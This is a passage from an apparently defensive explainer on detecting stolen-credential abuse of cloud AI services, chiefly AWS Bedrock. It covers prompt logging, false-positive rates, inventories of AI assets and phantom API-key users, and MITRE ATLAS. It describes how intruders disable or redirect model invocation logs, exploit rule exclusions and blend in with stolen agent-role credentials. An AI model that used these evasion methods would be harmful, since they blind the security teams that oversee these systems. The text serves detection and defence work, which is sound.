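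### Attackers check the prompt log and sometimes disable it

Prompt logging is a risk to anyone who resells stolen access, because it exposes their buyers' conversations. Attackers therefore often check whether it is on before they use a model, as the intruder in November 2025 did. CloudTrail records this check because the call involved, GetModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration, is a management event. The call is a useful warning sign because the retailer's assistant never needs it to answer a customer.

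In 2024, Sysdig also saw attackers delete the logging configuration. This stopped the prompt log, but CloudTrail still recorded the deletion and the model calls that followed. Responders could see who had called which model, but not the prompts they had sent.

An attacker can also leave logging on and send the log somewhere else. Elastic's detection rule *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* (2026) covers both deletion and redirection. Redirection is harder to notice, because logging still shows as on while the company's security tools receive nothing. Elastic warns that the new destination could be a bucket the attacker controls. AWS only accepts destinations in the same account and region, so the attacker would have to create or take over a bucket inside the victim's account, which would leave further traces.

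Elastic gives the rule a high severity because every rule that reads prompts depends on this setting. But administrators also change it for ordinary reasons, such as moving logs to a new bucket, so the analyst has to check whether the company owns the new destination and whether anyone is monitoring it.

### The defaults on Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft and Google also record changes to an account's setup by default, but they have recorded less about model calls than AWS. As of 2025, Azure's activity log kept records of changes to resources for 90 days. Calls to an Azure OpenAI model went into a separate resource log, which Azure kept only after the customer created a "diagnostic setting" specifying where to send it. The log left out the text of prompts and answers, so companies that wanted the text had to record it in their own application or gateway.

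Google Cloud kept its record of administrative changes for 400 days, and customers could not turn this logging off. It recorded calls to Vertex AI models in its Data Access logs, which were off by default. Customers could also choose to save prompts and answers to BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

With these defaults, a company whose stolen credentials were used on Azure or Google Cloud might see the attack in its usage figures or bill, but would have no log of the individual calls. On AWS, it would have a log of each call made through bedrock-runtime.

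### Why companies leave prompt logging off

AWS recommends prompt logging but leaves it off by default. Bhatnagar calls it a best practice in *Configure model invocation logging in Amazon Bedrock by using AWS CloudFormation*. Binadox, which sells cloud-management software, writes in *Mastering AWS Bedrock Security* that companies may hesitate because the logs can be very large and can contain customer data or trade secrets.

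Price alone is a weak reason to go without these logs, because the fees are small for an assistant like the retailer's. Suppose it answers a million questions a month, and each question leads to three model calls with 20 KB of text apiece. The prompt log would grow by about 60 GB a month. In one of its examples, AWS uses a price of 50 cents per gigabyte for loading logs into CloudWatch, which would make the monthly charge about $30. Data events cost 10 cents per 100,000, so five per question would add $5. Storage costs extra, as does any SIEM that charges by volume, and a busy S3 bucket can produce far more events than an assistant.

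Privacy is a better reason to leave prompt logging off. Customers give the assistant their names and addresses, and sometimes explain that they are returning something because of an illness or a death. The log keeps a second copy of all this where engineers, analysts and possibly intruders can read it. Brucato and Clark report that the attacker in November 2025 collected CloudWatch logs and files from S3. Bedrock can store prompts in either service, so if the victim had turned prompt logging on, the attacker might have been able to read the conversations as well.

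Binadox recommends encrypting the log, restricting access to it and deleting old entries on a schedule. These measures reduce the risk, but the prompts are useful in an investigation only if someone can still read them.

The retailer can turn on prompt logging with almost no loss of privacy in regions where it doesn't use Bedrock, because no customer messages should pass through those regions. Any prompt that appears there deserves attention. Logging may also deter some attackers, since the proxy program in Brucato's first case rejects AWS keys that have logging enabled.

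## Why do log-based rules produce so many false positives?

Attacks make up a tiny share of the activity in a cloud account, so even a rule that rarely flags legitimate activity can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Such a rule is also hard to write, because attackers make the same API calls as developers.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a company makes one million model calls a day, and 20 of them come from an intruder. The company's detection rule flags 90% of the malicious calls but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so its precision is under 2%.

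The general formula uses the share of calls that are malicious (p, the base rate), the rule's recall (r) and the share of harmless calls that it wrongly flags (f):

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Only 0.002% of calls are malicious (p = 0.00002), so false alerts far outnumber real ones. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false positive rate, f, to 0.0018%, or one false alert for every 56,000 harmless calls.

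Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies the base-rate fallacy to computer security. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy and forgetting how rare the condition being tested for is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion.

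The false alerts take time to check. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of security operations at a large internet company, reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate a serious alert. At that pace, the 1,018 alerts in the example would keep 21 to 42 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift every day. A company without that many analysts will leave most of the alerts unread. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson thought that most people lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false.

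The base rate depends on the attack, however. The role-play campaign that Wiz described made about 75,000 model calls in 48 hours, or 37,500 a day. The same rule would raise almost 34,000 true alerts a day against that campaign and only about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 97%. Precision would be much lower for the early steps of an attack, such as listing the models, because they produce few events and a busy account can produce thousands of similar legitimate ones in a day.

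### Attackers make the same calls as developers

An intruder with a stolen key sends the same Converse or InvokeModel request as the retailer's assistant. Torkura described this overlap between attacks and routine work.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has studied this problem in ATT&CK, its catalogue of techniques for attacking computer systems in general. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines an ambiguous technique as one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent". Looking up a computer's network settings is an example, since administrators and intruders both do it. The definition depends on what defenders can observe, so a better log, such as the prompt log for a model call, can make a technique less ambiguous.

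Ambiguous techniques lead to benign triggers, which are alerts from a rule that worked as intended on activity that had a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that detects guardrail deletion also fires when an engineer deletes one under a change ticket. Some researchers reserve "false positive" for cases where the rule matched activity it wasn't meant to match, but the analyst has to check a harmless event either way. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives* (2022), and concluded that benign triggers account for most false positives. Correcting mistakes in a rule's logic doesn't prevent these alerts. To recognize them as harmless, the analyst needs information that the event doesn't contain, such as the change ticket.

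### Using context to judge intent

Feffer and colleagues sort that information into three kinds:

- **Peripheral context** comes from outside the company, such as reports on which attackers are targeting its industry and how they work.
- **Chain context** is what else happened before, during or after the event. For example, attackers often send stolen files out of a network right after packing them into an archive.
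- **Technique context** is the detail of the action itself: who did it, what exactly they did, when, and where.

Most of the chain rules in *Context to Determine Intent*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, link only two techniques. A longer chain is more specific, but it misses an attacker who skips a step.

The same approach works for Bedrock model calls, where technique context is the most useful. The retailer's agent uses one role to call one model, at a rate that follows the number of customers on the website. A call from an engineer's key to a different model at night doesn't fit that pattern. But if an intruder steals the agent role's credentials and calls the usual model, the role and model both look normal, and only the source address or timing may reveal the intruder. MITRE's flowchart puts the use of stolen credentials under "legitimate user access", alongside the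 work of real employees.

Listing the available models is even weaker evidence of intent, because developers, deployment scripts and inventory tools all do it. Chain context helps. In the September 2025 intrusion, the web server's role had tried and failed to create a user before it listed the models, and a web server doesn't need to do either. Peripheral context also helps, because the key-testing scripts that McCloskey examined list the models in each region, while a developer usually needs only one region. However, an inventory tool may also go through every region.

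A request for a higher quota could mean that the retailer is about to launch a new product or that an intruder wants to make more calls. An analyst is more likely to find out which from the retailer's launch calendar than from its AWS logs. But quota requests are rare, so the low base rate of attacks is less of a problem. If engineers make 12 requests a year and an intruder makes one, a rule that flags them all has a precision of only 8%, but it produces just 13 alerts a year, and an analyst can ask the engineers about each one.

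### Choosing logs that can settle the question

Rules can use only the context that someone has collected. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, February 2026) extended the research with minimum telemetry requirements, the smallest set of log sources and fields that can detect an ambiguous technique. A log belongs in the set if it helps separate malicious activity from harmless activity and is detailed, prompt and reliable enough to justify the cost of collecting it.

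The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* gives six steps for finding this set of logs. The team describes the malicious and harmless uses of the technique, studies how people carry it out, and looks for patterns that distinguish the two. It then matches those patterns to logs, drops any log that adds nothing, and tests the rest by emulating the attack. For the retailer's model calls, the result might be CloudTrail's record of the principal, the model and the source address, plus the prompt log if the retailer also needs to know what the caller asked.

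When several logs could serve the same purpose, a telemetry confidence score ranks them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* lists seven metrics. The table's last column applies them to the retailer's choice between CloudTrail and the prompt log.

| Metric | What it measures | CloudTrail and the prompt log compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How rich and precise each entry is | The prompt log has the text; CloudTrail has the source address |
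| Noise level | How many events the log produces (quieter logs score higher) | Both grow with every model call |
| Timeliness | How soon an event reaches the analyst's tools | The retailer can make a test call and time it |
| Context | How much the log helps to reveal intent | The prompt log shows what the caller wanted; CloudTrail shows who called and from where |
| Coverage | How many techniques, and versions of each, the log can show | CloudTrail can record calls through bedrock-mantle; the prompt log can't |
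| Robustness | How hard it is for an attacker to evade or tamper with the evidence | An intruder can switch off the prompt log but can't edit CloudTrail's event history |
| Cost | Whatever the company wants to count (optional) | The prompt log adds a privacy risk |

Fidelity has a scale of one to four, and the next five metrics have a scale of one to five. The company defines its own scale for cost if it uses that metric. The log's total is the sum of its scores.

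The score is a simple sum, so every point has the same weight, which is questionable when the goal is to judge intent. A fast log with little noise but no evidence of the caller's purpose can outscore a noisier log with plenty of it. The score also rates the log, not the rules that use it. Cunningham and Feffer say that companies including Microsoft and CrowdStrike validated the scoring method, but they don't report whether it reduced anyone's false positives, and they ask defenders to try it and share their results.

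### Why normal model use is hard to define

A rule can compare activity with a baseline, a record of what is normal for an account or principal, instead of looking for a fixed pattern. This works best when normal activity changes slowly, but there are several reasons to expect it to change quickly in AI workloads.

Legitimate use comes in bursts. At a million questions a month, the retailer's assistant averages 100,000 model calls a day. Questions about returns might triple that after Christmas, and a rule that alerts at twice the average would then fire every day for weeks. The retailer could raise the threshold and still catch a large attack. The 61,000 requests that Sysdig recorded within three hours are about five times what the assistant averages in that time. But at the company with a million calls a day, they would add only 49% to the usual traffic, which could look like a normal peak.

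The models change too. Brucato and Clark recommend watching for calls to a model that nobody in the account uses. This rule is sensible, but it also fires whenever a developer tries a new release. If the retailer moves its assistant to a new model, the rule could produce 100,000 alerts on the first day unless it groups them or someone updates the list of approved models.

Regions are another weak signal. Bedrock can route a call to a different region when capacity is short, so a rule that flags unfamiliar regions has to distinguish the region the application called from the one where the model ran.

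Agents make the number of model calls hard to predict even when the number of customers is steady. A simple question may take two calls and a difficult one ten. Editing the agent's instructions can suddenly double its calls, and a broken order lookup may make it retry repeatedly. Agents can also work at any hour, so activity outside office hours is a poor sign of an attack.

Separate baselines for each principal solve part of the problem. An engineer's key that suddenly makes thousands of calls will stand out from its history, even if the company's total barely changes. These baselines help less if the intruder has stolen the credentials of the busiest role, or uses the "burn and rotate" method to create service accounts that have no history.

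Updating the baselines often reduces false alerts after a legitimate change, but it also lets an attacker gradually train the system to treat their activity as normal, as Axelsson pointed out in 2000. If an intruder is already using the account when the system learns its baseline, the baseline will include their calls as well.

### What studies of security teams have found

Researchers have measured false positives in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that review a company's alerts. Their data comes from networks, servers and cloud systems in general, not from GenAI workloads specifically.

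*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed count. It compares 115 million alerts that a network-monitoring tool raised at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022 with reports on the 11 successful attacks from that period. The centre's nine-person SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to a successful attack, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% came from failed attacks.

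A failed attack is still malicious, so the rules were right far more often than the 0.01% figure suggests. But a team looking for successful break-ins still has to review the alerts about failed ones. The network tool also could not have detected four of the 11 attacks. The centre keeps part of its network open to outside researchers, which makes malicious connections harder to spot, so the percentages may not hold for an ordinary company.

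Surveys cover more organisations but rely on what people report. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. SANS, a security training company, had about 300 respondents, judging by the published counts. A fifth said they encountered false positives "very frequently", which the survey defined as over 80%. Only 43% of organisations track their false positive rate, so many of those answers must be estimates.

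In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), which drew on 444 respondents, practitioners complained of uncorrelated alerts and too little context, but they most often cited a lack of skilled staff.

Estimates of how many alerts a typical team receives vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) covers a Ponemon Institute study that found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, of which seven staff investigated 37%. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security teams, cites a median of roughly 100 a day and close to 1,000 in the largest organisations. A few companies with unusually many alerts can raise an average, and there is no standard way to count alerts.

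By the Ponemon figures, each person also investigates about 230 alerts a day, or one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. Li and colleagues gave a figure of 10 to 20 minutes for a serious alert. Most of the investigations in the Ponemon study must therefore have been brief, or software did much of the investigating. Crogl, which sells AI software for security teams, commissioned the study.

The study by Li and colleagues is the closest to cloud workloads. At the company they worked with, 80% of the alerts that needed a person's attention came from cloud systems, and the most common attack there was cryptojacking. The company's security team protects large-scale cloud infrastructure, so this share is probably higher than at most companies.

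A few rules can produce most of the noise. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) shows a week of alerts from one company in which six rules fired 15,060 times. The rules belonged to Falco, an open-source tool and one of several detection tools at the company.

Uetz and colleagues also tested ways of ranking alerts so that analysts see the most likely attacks first. Across eight datasets, sorting by severity put a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 72% of the time on average. A score that also included how rare, varied, concentrated and irregular the alerts were raised this to 92%. The irregularity measure is based on the assumption that harmless automation runs on a schedule, which fits poorly with an agent that calls a model whenever a customer asks something.

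### What teams do about the noise

The usual response to a noisy rule is to add an exclusion, which stops the rule from alerting on a particular harmless cause. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to Sigma's public rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

Each exclusion reduces false positives but can also help attackers avoid detection. Of the exclusions based on a file's path, 64.1% would cover any program given the right file name. Cloud rules can have the same weakness. If the retailer excludes sessions called "deploy" from its rule on model listings, an intruder can avoid the rule by using that name. Excluding the agent's role from a rule on call volume is also risky, because the rule would then miss calls made with that role's stolen credentials.

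Teams also use software to sort alerts after a rule has fired. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, relays a criticism that these tools are "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with large numbers of poor alerts instead of fixing the rules that cause them. There is also little evidence of how well the tools work in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications and found that only a small part of the core research tested its methods in working SOCs.

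Language models can now look up related logs before deciding whether to close an alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, using 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from attacks. With each of five common ways of organising their work, the models missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. They often closed an alert because a search had returned nothing, although an empty result shows only that one search failed. The researchers' own system, which uses a second agent to challenge each proposed decision and a third to judge it, missed 3.1%.

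The test was easier than it sounds because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false positives, slightly better than the new system.

Attacks were also far more common in the test than in a real SOC. The published scores imply that the system wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would pass on roughly 118 alerts from a queue of 10,000 with one real attack, which is about the proportion that Yang and colleagues found. At most one of the 118 would be real, so precision would still be less than 1%, but analysts would have almost 9,900 fewer alerts to read.

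## Why is it hard to keep an inventory of AI assets, and how does that weaken detection?

A rule can flag calls to models that nobody in the account normally uses, but only if it has a list of the models people do use. That list is hard to keep accurate because any team with the right permissions can start using a model without installing anything. Some of the resources that teams create also don't appear in security teams' asset-tracking tools.

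### What the inventory has to contain

The draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for an inventory of models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. NIST drew up this list for AI that companies use in their own cyber defence, but it suits other workloads too. The draft received more than 1,400 comments, and NIST (2026) was still developing the profile in May.

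For an assistant like the retailer's, the inventory would include fine-tuning jobs, which train an existing model further on a company's own examples.

| Asset | What to record | How a security team can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Which application calls each one, and in which region | Trying a new model creates no resource |
| Endpoints | Which applications use bedrock-runtime and which use bedrock-mantle | Developers can switch with small changes to their code |
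| Agents | Their instructions, functions and role | They run on AWS's servers, so the company has no machine to scan |
| Knowledge bases | Their source buckets and vector index | The bucket looks like any other storage |
| Guardrails | Which applications use each one | A guardrail can exist without protecting anything |
| Fine-tuning jobs | The training files and the resulting model | The job ends, but the model and its training bucket remain |
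| API keys | Owner, purpose and expiry date | AWS cannot list some of them |
| Principals | Who can use or change each of the above | Several applications may share one role |

An inventory needs to record the links between assets as well as the assets themselves. *Detect Amazon Bedrock misconfigurations with Datadog Cloud Security* gives the example of a custom model whose training data sits in a bucket that anyone can write to. An inventory that listed the model and the bucket separately would not show that outsiders could tamper with the model's training.

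Gateways hide some of these links. If five of the retailer's applications call Bedrock through one gateway, CloudTrail records the gateway's role as the caller for all five. The security team then needs the gateway's logs to tell the applications apart. On bedrock-mantle, a gateway can also label each request, for example with a team name, and AWS copies the label into the CloudTrail event if the customer has turned on data events.

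Assets also turn up in regions that nobody monitors. The retailer's assistant may run in Ireland while a developer tests an agent in Oregon because a new model came out there first. Some AI also comes inside software that the company bought for another purpose, and NIST acknowledges that this AI can be difficult to identify.

### The hidden users behind Bedrock API keys

In 2025, AWS introduced API keys for Bedrock. A program sends its key, a string of characters, with each request to prove it has access. The keys are simpler to use than AWS's usual credentials, but they make it harder to keep an inventory of AI assets.

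AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* describes what happens when an engineer creates a long-term key in the Bedrock console:

1. AWS creates a new user with a name such as BedrockAPIKey-0g21.
2. It gives the user a standard set of permissions called AmazonBedrockLimitedAccess.
3. It creates the key and links it to that user.

Creating the engineer's key also added a principal to the account. The new user's name doesn't show who wanted the key or which application it is for, so the security team has to work that out from CloudTrail or ask around. The user's permissions are also broader than their name suggests. According to Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, they included over half of all Bedrock actions. Anyone holding a key that an engineer made to test a chatbot could therefore delete the retailer's guardrail.

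These users can remain after they are no longer needed. A long-term key can last anywhere from one day to forever, and AWS's own example lasts 36,500 days, about a century. Deleting the key does not delete the user, and Trend Micro's *Check for Long-Term API Keys* lists that as a separate step. The security company BeyondTrust calls them "phantom users" and has published a free tool that finds them. BeyondTrust's *The AWS Bedrock API keys security toolkit* (2026) sorts them into active users, orphaned users with no working credentials, and users at risk because someone has given them ordinary AWS access keys, which keep working after the Bedrock key is revoked.

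The tool searches for names that begin with "BedrockAPIKey-", so it would miss a Bedrock key that an engineer had attached to an existing user called, for example, "website-deploy". To find every long-term key, a company has to check all its users for Bedrock credentials. AWS offers an automated check that does this every 24 hours.

An engineer's own computer generates short-term keys, so CloudTrail has no record of their creation and AWS has no list of them. They last for up to 12 hours and have the same permissions as the principal that created them. The first trace appears when someone uses a key, because CloudTrail marks calls made with a Bedrock API key. AWS and Wiz suggest that a company that needs neither type ban both across all its AWS accounts.

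Knowing what a phantom user is for makes one kind of attack easy to recognize. Elastic's rule *AWS IAM Credentials Added to a Bedrock API Key Phantom User* raises an alert when someone gives such a user an ordinary access key or lets it sign in to the console. Elastic knows of no legitimate reason to do either, so creating an access key, which is normally ambiguous, is a clear sign of an attack when the key is for a phantom user.

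### How errors in the inventory affect detection

Suppose the retailer's assistant uses one model, and the security team sets an alert for calls to any other. An intruder who tried nine models, as the attacker did in November 2025, would trigger the alert at least eight times. Many companies could use such a rule, since Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) found that 42% of organisations using managed models depended on a single model.

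The rule treats every model on the list as normal and alerts on any other, so it raises false alerts when the assistant switches to a model that hasn't been added. An intruder can also call a retired model without raising an alert if that model is still on the list.

Leaving an endpoint out of the inventory weakens detection more than leaving out a model. Suppose the marketing department builds a tool that uses bedrock-mantle and doesn't tell the security team. The team has no reason to turn on logging for that endpoint, so if an intruder steals the tool's credentials, the detection rule has no logged model calls to check.

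Errors have the opposite effect when the inventory lists things to watch. The retailer might have a rule that raises an alert when anyone outside the content team changes a file in a bucket that feeds a knowledge base. If marketing has its own knowledge base and its bucket isn't on the list, an intruder can poison the documents there without triggering an alert. If the bucket is on the list and stays there after marketing disconnects it and uses it to store product photographs, the rule will flag routine uploads.

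Automated inventories can have this second problem too. AWS Config records the resources in an account and their settings. According to AWS, a deleted Bedrock data source, which connects a knowledge base to its files, can take up to 92 hours to show as deleted in Config. A rule that took its list of buckets from Config could raise false alerts for almost four days.

Exclusions go out of date as well. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* advises companies to exclude known maintenance identities from the rule after checking them. If the retailer retires a maintenance script but keeps its key and its exclusion, anyone who steals the key can delete Bedrock resources without triggering that rule.

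### How companies find unlisted assets

The most direct way to build an inventory is to list resources through AWS Config or by querying each service. This finds even resources that nobody has used, but Config's coverage has lagged behind Bedrock's features. Config began recording guardrails and knowledge bases in AWS's China regions in July 2025 (AWS, 2025). It added Bedrock flows, S3 vector indexes and several parts of AgentCore only in September 2026 (AWS, 2026). Before then, a company that relied on Config had an inventory that left out all its flows.

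*Supported resources*, AWS's documentation for another of its discovery tools, lists agents and custom models among the resources that Config doesn't cover and that need separate queries. It also lists knowledge bases, which Config now records, so even AWS's list of gaps is partly out of date.

Configuration checks also run on a schedule. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, points out that hourly or daily scans are too slow for attacks like the one in November 2025, when an intruder became an administrator in eight minutes. Nuth works for Tenable, which sells tools that monitor activity as it happens, but the speed of that attack supports the point. An intruder could use a new Bedrock user's key for 23 hours before a daily scan found the user.

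Audit logs show what people use, even if nobody registered it. If CloudTrail records a call from an unfamiliar role to an unfamiliar model, the team has found either an unlisted application or an intruder. The logs don't show resources that had no activity during the period they cover. By default, they also omit model calls made through bedrock-mantle.

Bills and usage figures help to fill these gaps. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds Amazon CloudWatch metrics for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) reports that AWS has published usage metrics for bedrock-mantle since June 2026, including the number of requests and tokens for each model and project. These metrics could show the retailer that someone in its account was calling a model through that endpoint, but they would not identify the principal. Nuth notes that LLMjacking sometimes shows up in billing before it does in security tools.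 However, a small experiment may cost too little for anyone to notice, and a model running on the company's own server appears on the bill as ordinary computing.

Network monitoring can find employees and programs that connect to outside AI services. NIST suggests sorting traffic by whether it comes from people inside the company, ordinary automated processes, the company's AI tools, or outside. Monitoring works best for traffic that crosses a network the company controls. It would not detect an employee using a chatbot on their own phone, or a software supplier sending the company's data to a model from the supplier's own servers.

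Code scanning can find an AI application before it goes live by searching for model names, AI libraries and keys. All long-term Bedrock keys start with ABSK. Wiz explains that a longer pattern produces very few false matches but finds only keys whose users have the standard BedrockAPIKey name. Searching for ABSK alone finds the other keys too, but produces more false matches. Code scanning misses anything that an engineer set up by hand in the AWS console, and it can add applications to the inventory that nobody deployed.

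These methods are more useful together because a disagreement between them is worth investigating. For example, if the bill includes a model that appears in neither the code nor the logs, someone should find out who is calling it.

### How much AI use is unlisted?

Surveys suggest that many security teams have only partial visibility into the AI their organisations use, but the figures vary with the question. Wiz and Gatepoint Research surveyed 96 organisations for Wiz's *AI Is Everywhere—But Security Teams Are Still Catching Up*, and 87% of respondents said their teams used AI services. Wiz reports that a quarter lacked visibility into which ones were running. Cycode, a code-security company, surveyed more than 400 security leaders and practitioners, focusing on AI in software development, and 81% lacked visibility into AI use, according to Digital IT News' *AI-Generated Code*. Wiz and Cycode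 both sell products that address the problem they measured.

Surveys of this kind could also understate the problem, because respondents can't report that an AI service is missing from the inventory if they have never heard of it.

"Shadow AI" means any AI use that an organisation hasn't approved, and much of it has little to do with cloud accounts. According to TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, the security company UpGuard found in late 2025 that more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI. An employee who pastes a contract into a personal chatbot account may leak data, but doesn't create anything in the employer's AWS account that an intruder could take over.

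The Ponemon Institute conducts an annual breach study sponsored by IBM. In the 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI (IBM, 2025). Only 37% had a finished AI governance policy, and only 34% of those regularly checked for unsanctioned AI, so about one in eight had both a policy and regular checks.

A year later, shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous share, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Part of the increase may come from companies getting better at spotting it. IBM (2026), which sells security software and consulting, also reports that more than 20% of organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and that cloud misconfigurations were one of the two most common causes, at 27%. Every organisation in these studies had been breached, so the percentages don't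 apply to companies in general.

Scans of cloud accounts don't rely on people's answers. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) reports data from more than 1,200 organisations monitored by Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software. On average, those that had adopted AI used at least four categories of AI service, and 29.5% had at least one AI credential stored in an insecure place. These results show how much there is to track, but not how much of it the organisations had already listed. Measuring that would require comparing each organisation's inventory with a scan of its accounts.

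The closest evidence comes from Wiz, which analysed hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025. At least 63% of organisations ran AI models on their own infrastructure. Of those, at least 68% had models bundled with third-party software, and 18% had only bundled models. Wiz suggests that some of that 18% may not fully realise they are running models.

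## What does MITRE ATLAS contain, and how well does it describe attacks on cloud AI?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK. It has entries for poisoned documents and altered agents, both of which matter to a company with a GenAI workload. However, an intruder in a cloud account mostly uses ordinary cloud techniques. ATT&CK describes more of those and gives much more guidance on detecting them.

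### How the catalogue is organised

Both catalogues describe attacks at several levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as stealing credentials. A technique is a general method of reaching that goal, and some techniques have narrower versions called sub-techniques. A procedure is the exact way a particular attacker used a technique. For example, when the attacker in November 2025 listed the models in the victim's account, the tactic was Discovery, the technique was Cloud Service Discovery, and the procedure was the series of API calls they made.

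The July release of ATLAS lists 16 tactics, 14 of which have counterparts in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers every way of reaching a model, from sending it prompts to getting full knowledge of its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on the model itself, for instance by training a substitute model to practise on.

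ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are defensive measures against particular techniques, and case studies, which break an attack down into the techniques it used. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025) notes that ATT&CK has separate pages on attacker groups, their software and their campaigns, while ATLAS has only the case studies. A defender who wants to know how a certain group usually works can look it up in ATT&CK, but will find it in ATLAS only if a case study mentions it.

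The entry for Cloud Service Discovery shows what MITRE records about a technique.

| Field | Content for Cloud Service Discovery |
|---|---|
| Number | AML.T0075 |
| Description | The attacker finds out which cloud services the victim uses, including security and logging services such as GuardDuty and CloudTrail. They may use tools that check credentials and list the models available from ten AI services, among them Bedrock, Azure and Vertex AI |
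| Reference | Sysdig's first report on LLMjacking |
| Platform | Enterprise |
| ATT&CK counterpart | T1526 |
| Maturity | Realized, meaning that attackers have used it in a real incident |
| Dates | Created in April 2025, last changed in May 2026 |

An engineer at the retailer could use this entry to understand the technique, but not to write a detection rule for it. The entry leaves out the API calls that list Bedrock's models and how to tell an intruder from an inventory tool that makes the same calls.

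AI Service Proxies, for example, is one of six sub-techniques under Acquire Infrastructure. MITRE added it in March 2026 to cover services that resell access to models, and the entry links to a case study of LLMjacking. The entry describes the technique from the point of view of the buyers, who may use the service to copy a model's abilities or generate malicious commands. A company whose keys the reseller stole can see the resulting model calls but not the purchases.

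### Origin and growth

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and other contributors, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS*. Much of the early work concerned models that classify things or make decisions, not models that write text.

In one of the case studies, Microsoft's red team, the staff who play the attacker in security tests, targeted a model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, used the copy to find inputs that the original handled badly, and got the original to approve resources it should have refused. An LLMjacker doesn't need to do any of this, because they want the model to work normally.

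MITRE launched the catalogue under its present name, ATLAS, in June 2021. The table shows how it has grown, using figures from MITRE's launch note (2021) and *Updates* (2025), Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* and CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
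| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 70 | 57 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS rose by about half between September 2025 and May 2026. The September release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, mostly about AI agents. Lateral Movement, which covers moving from one system to another, became the sixteenth tactic that autumn.

Other additions came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Sixteen companies contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the project had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and produced the first "rapid response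 report", a quick analysis of a new AI security incident.

Monthly releases should shorten the delay between an attack and its entry in ATLAS. Sysdig published its first LLMjacking report in May 2024, but MITRE didn't create the Cloud Service Discovery entry, which cites that report, until 11 months later.

They also make the catalogue harder to keep up with. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archived copy of the May release, includes the techniques Poison Training Data and Publish Poisoned Datasets. By the end of July, MITRE had renamed the first Training Data Poisoning and made the second a sub-technique of Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with a new number. If the retailer labels its detection rules with ATLAS techniques, it needs to record which release it used and check the labels from time to time.

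### How strong the evidence for each technique is

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three maturity levels:

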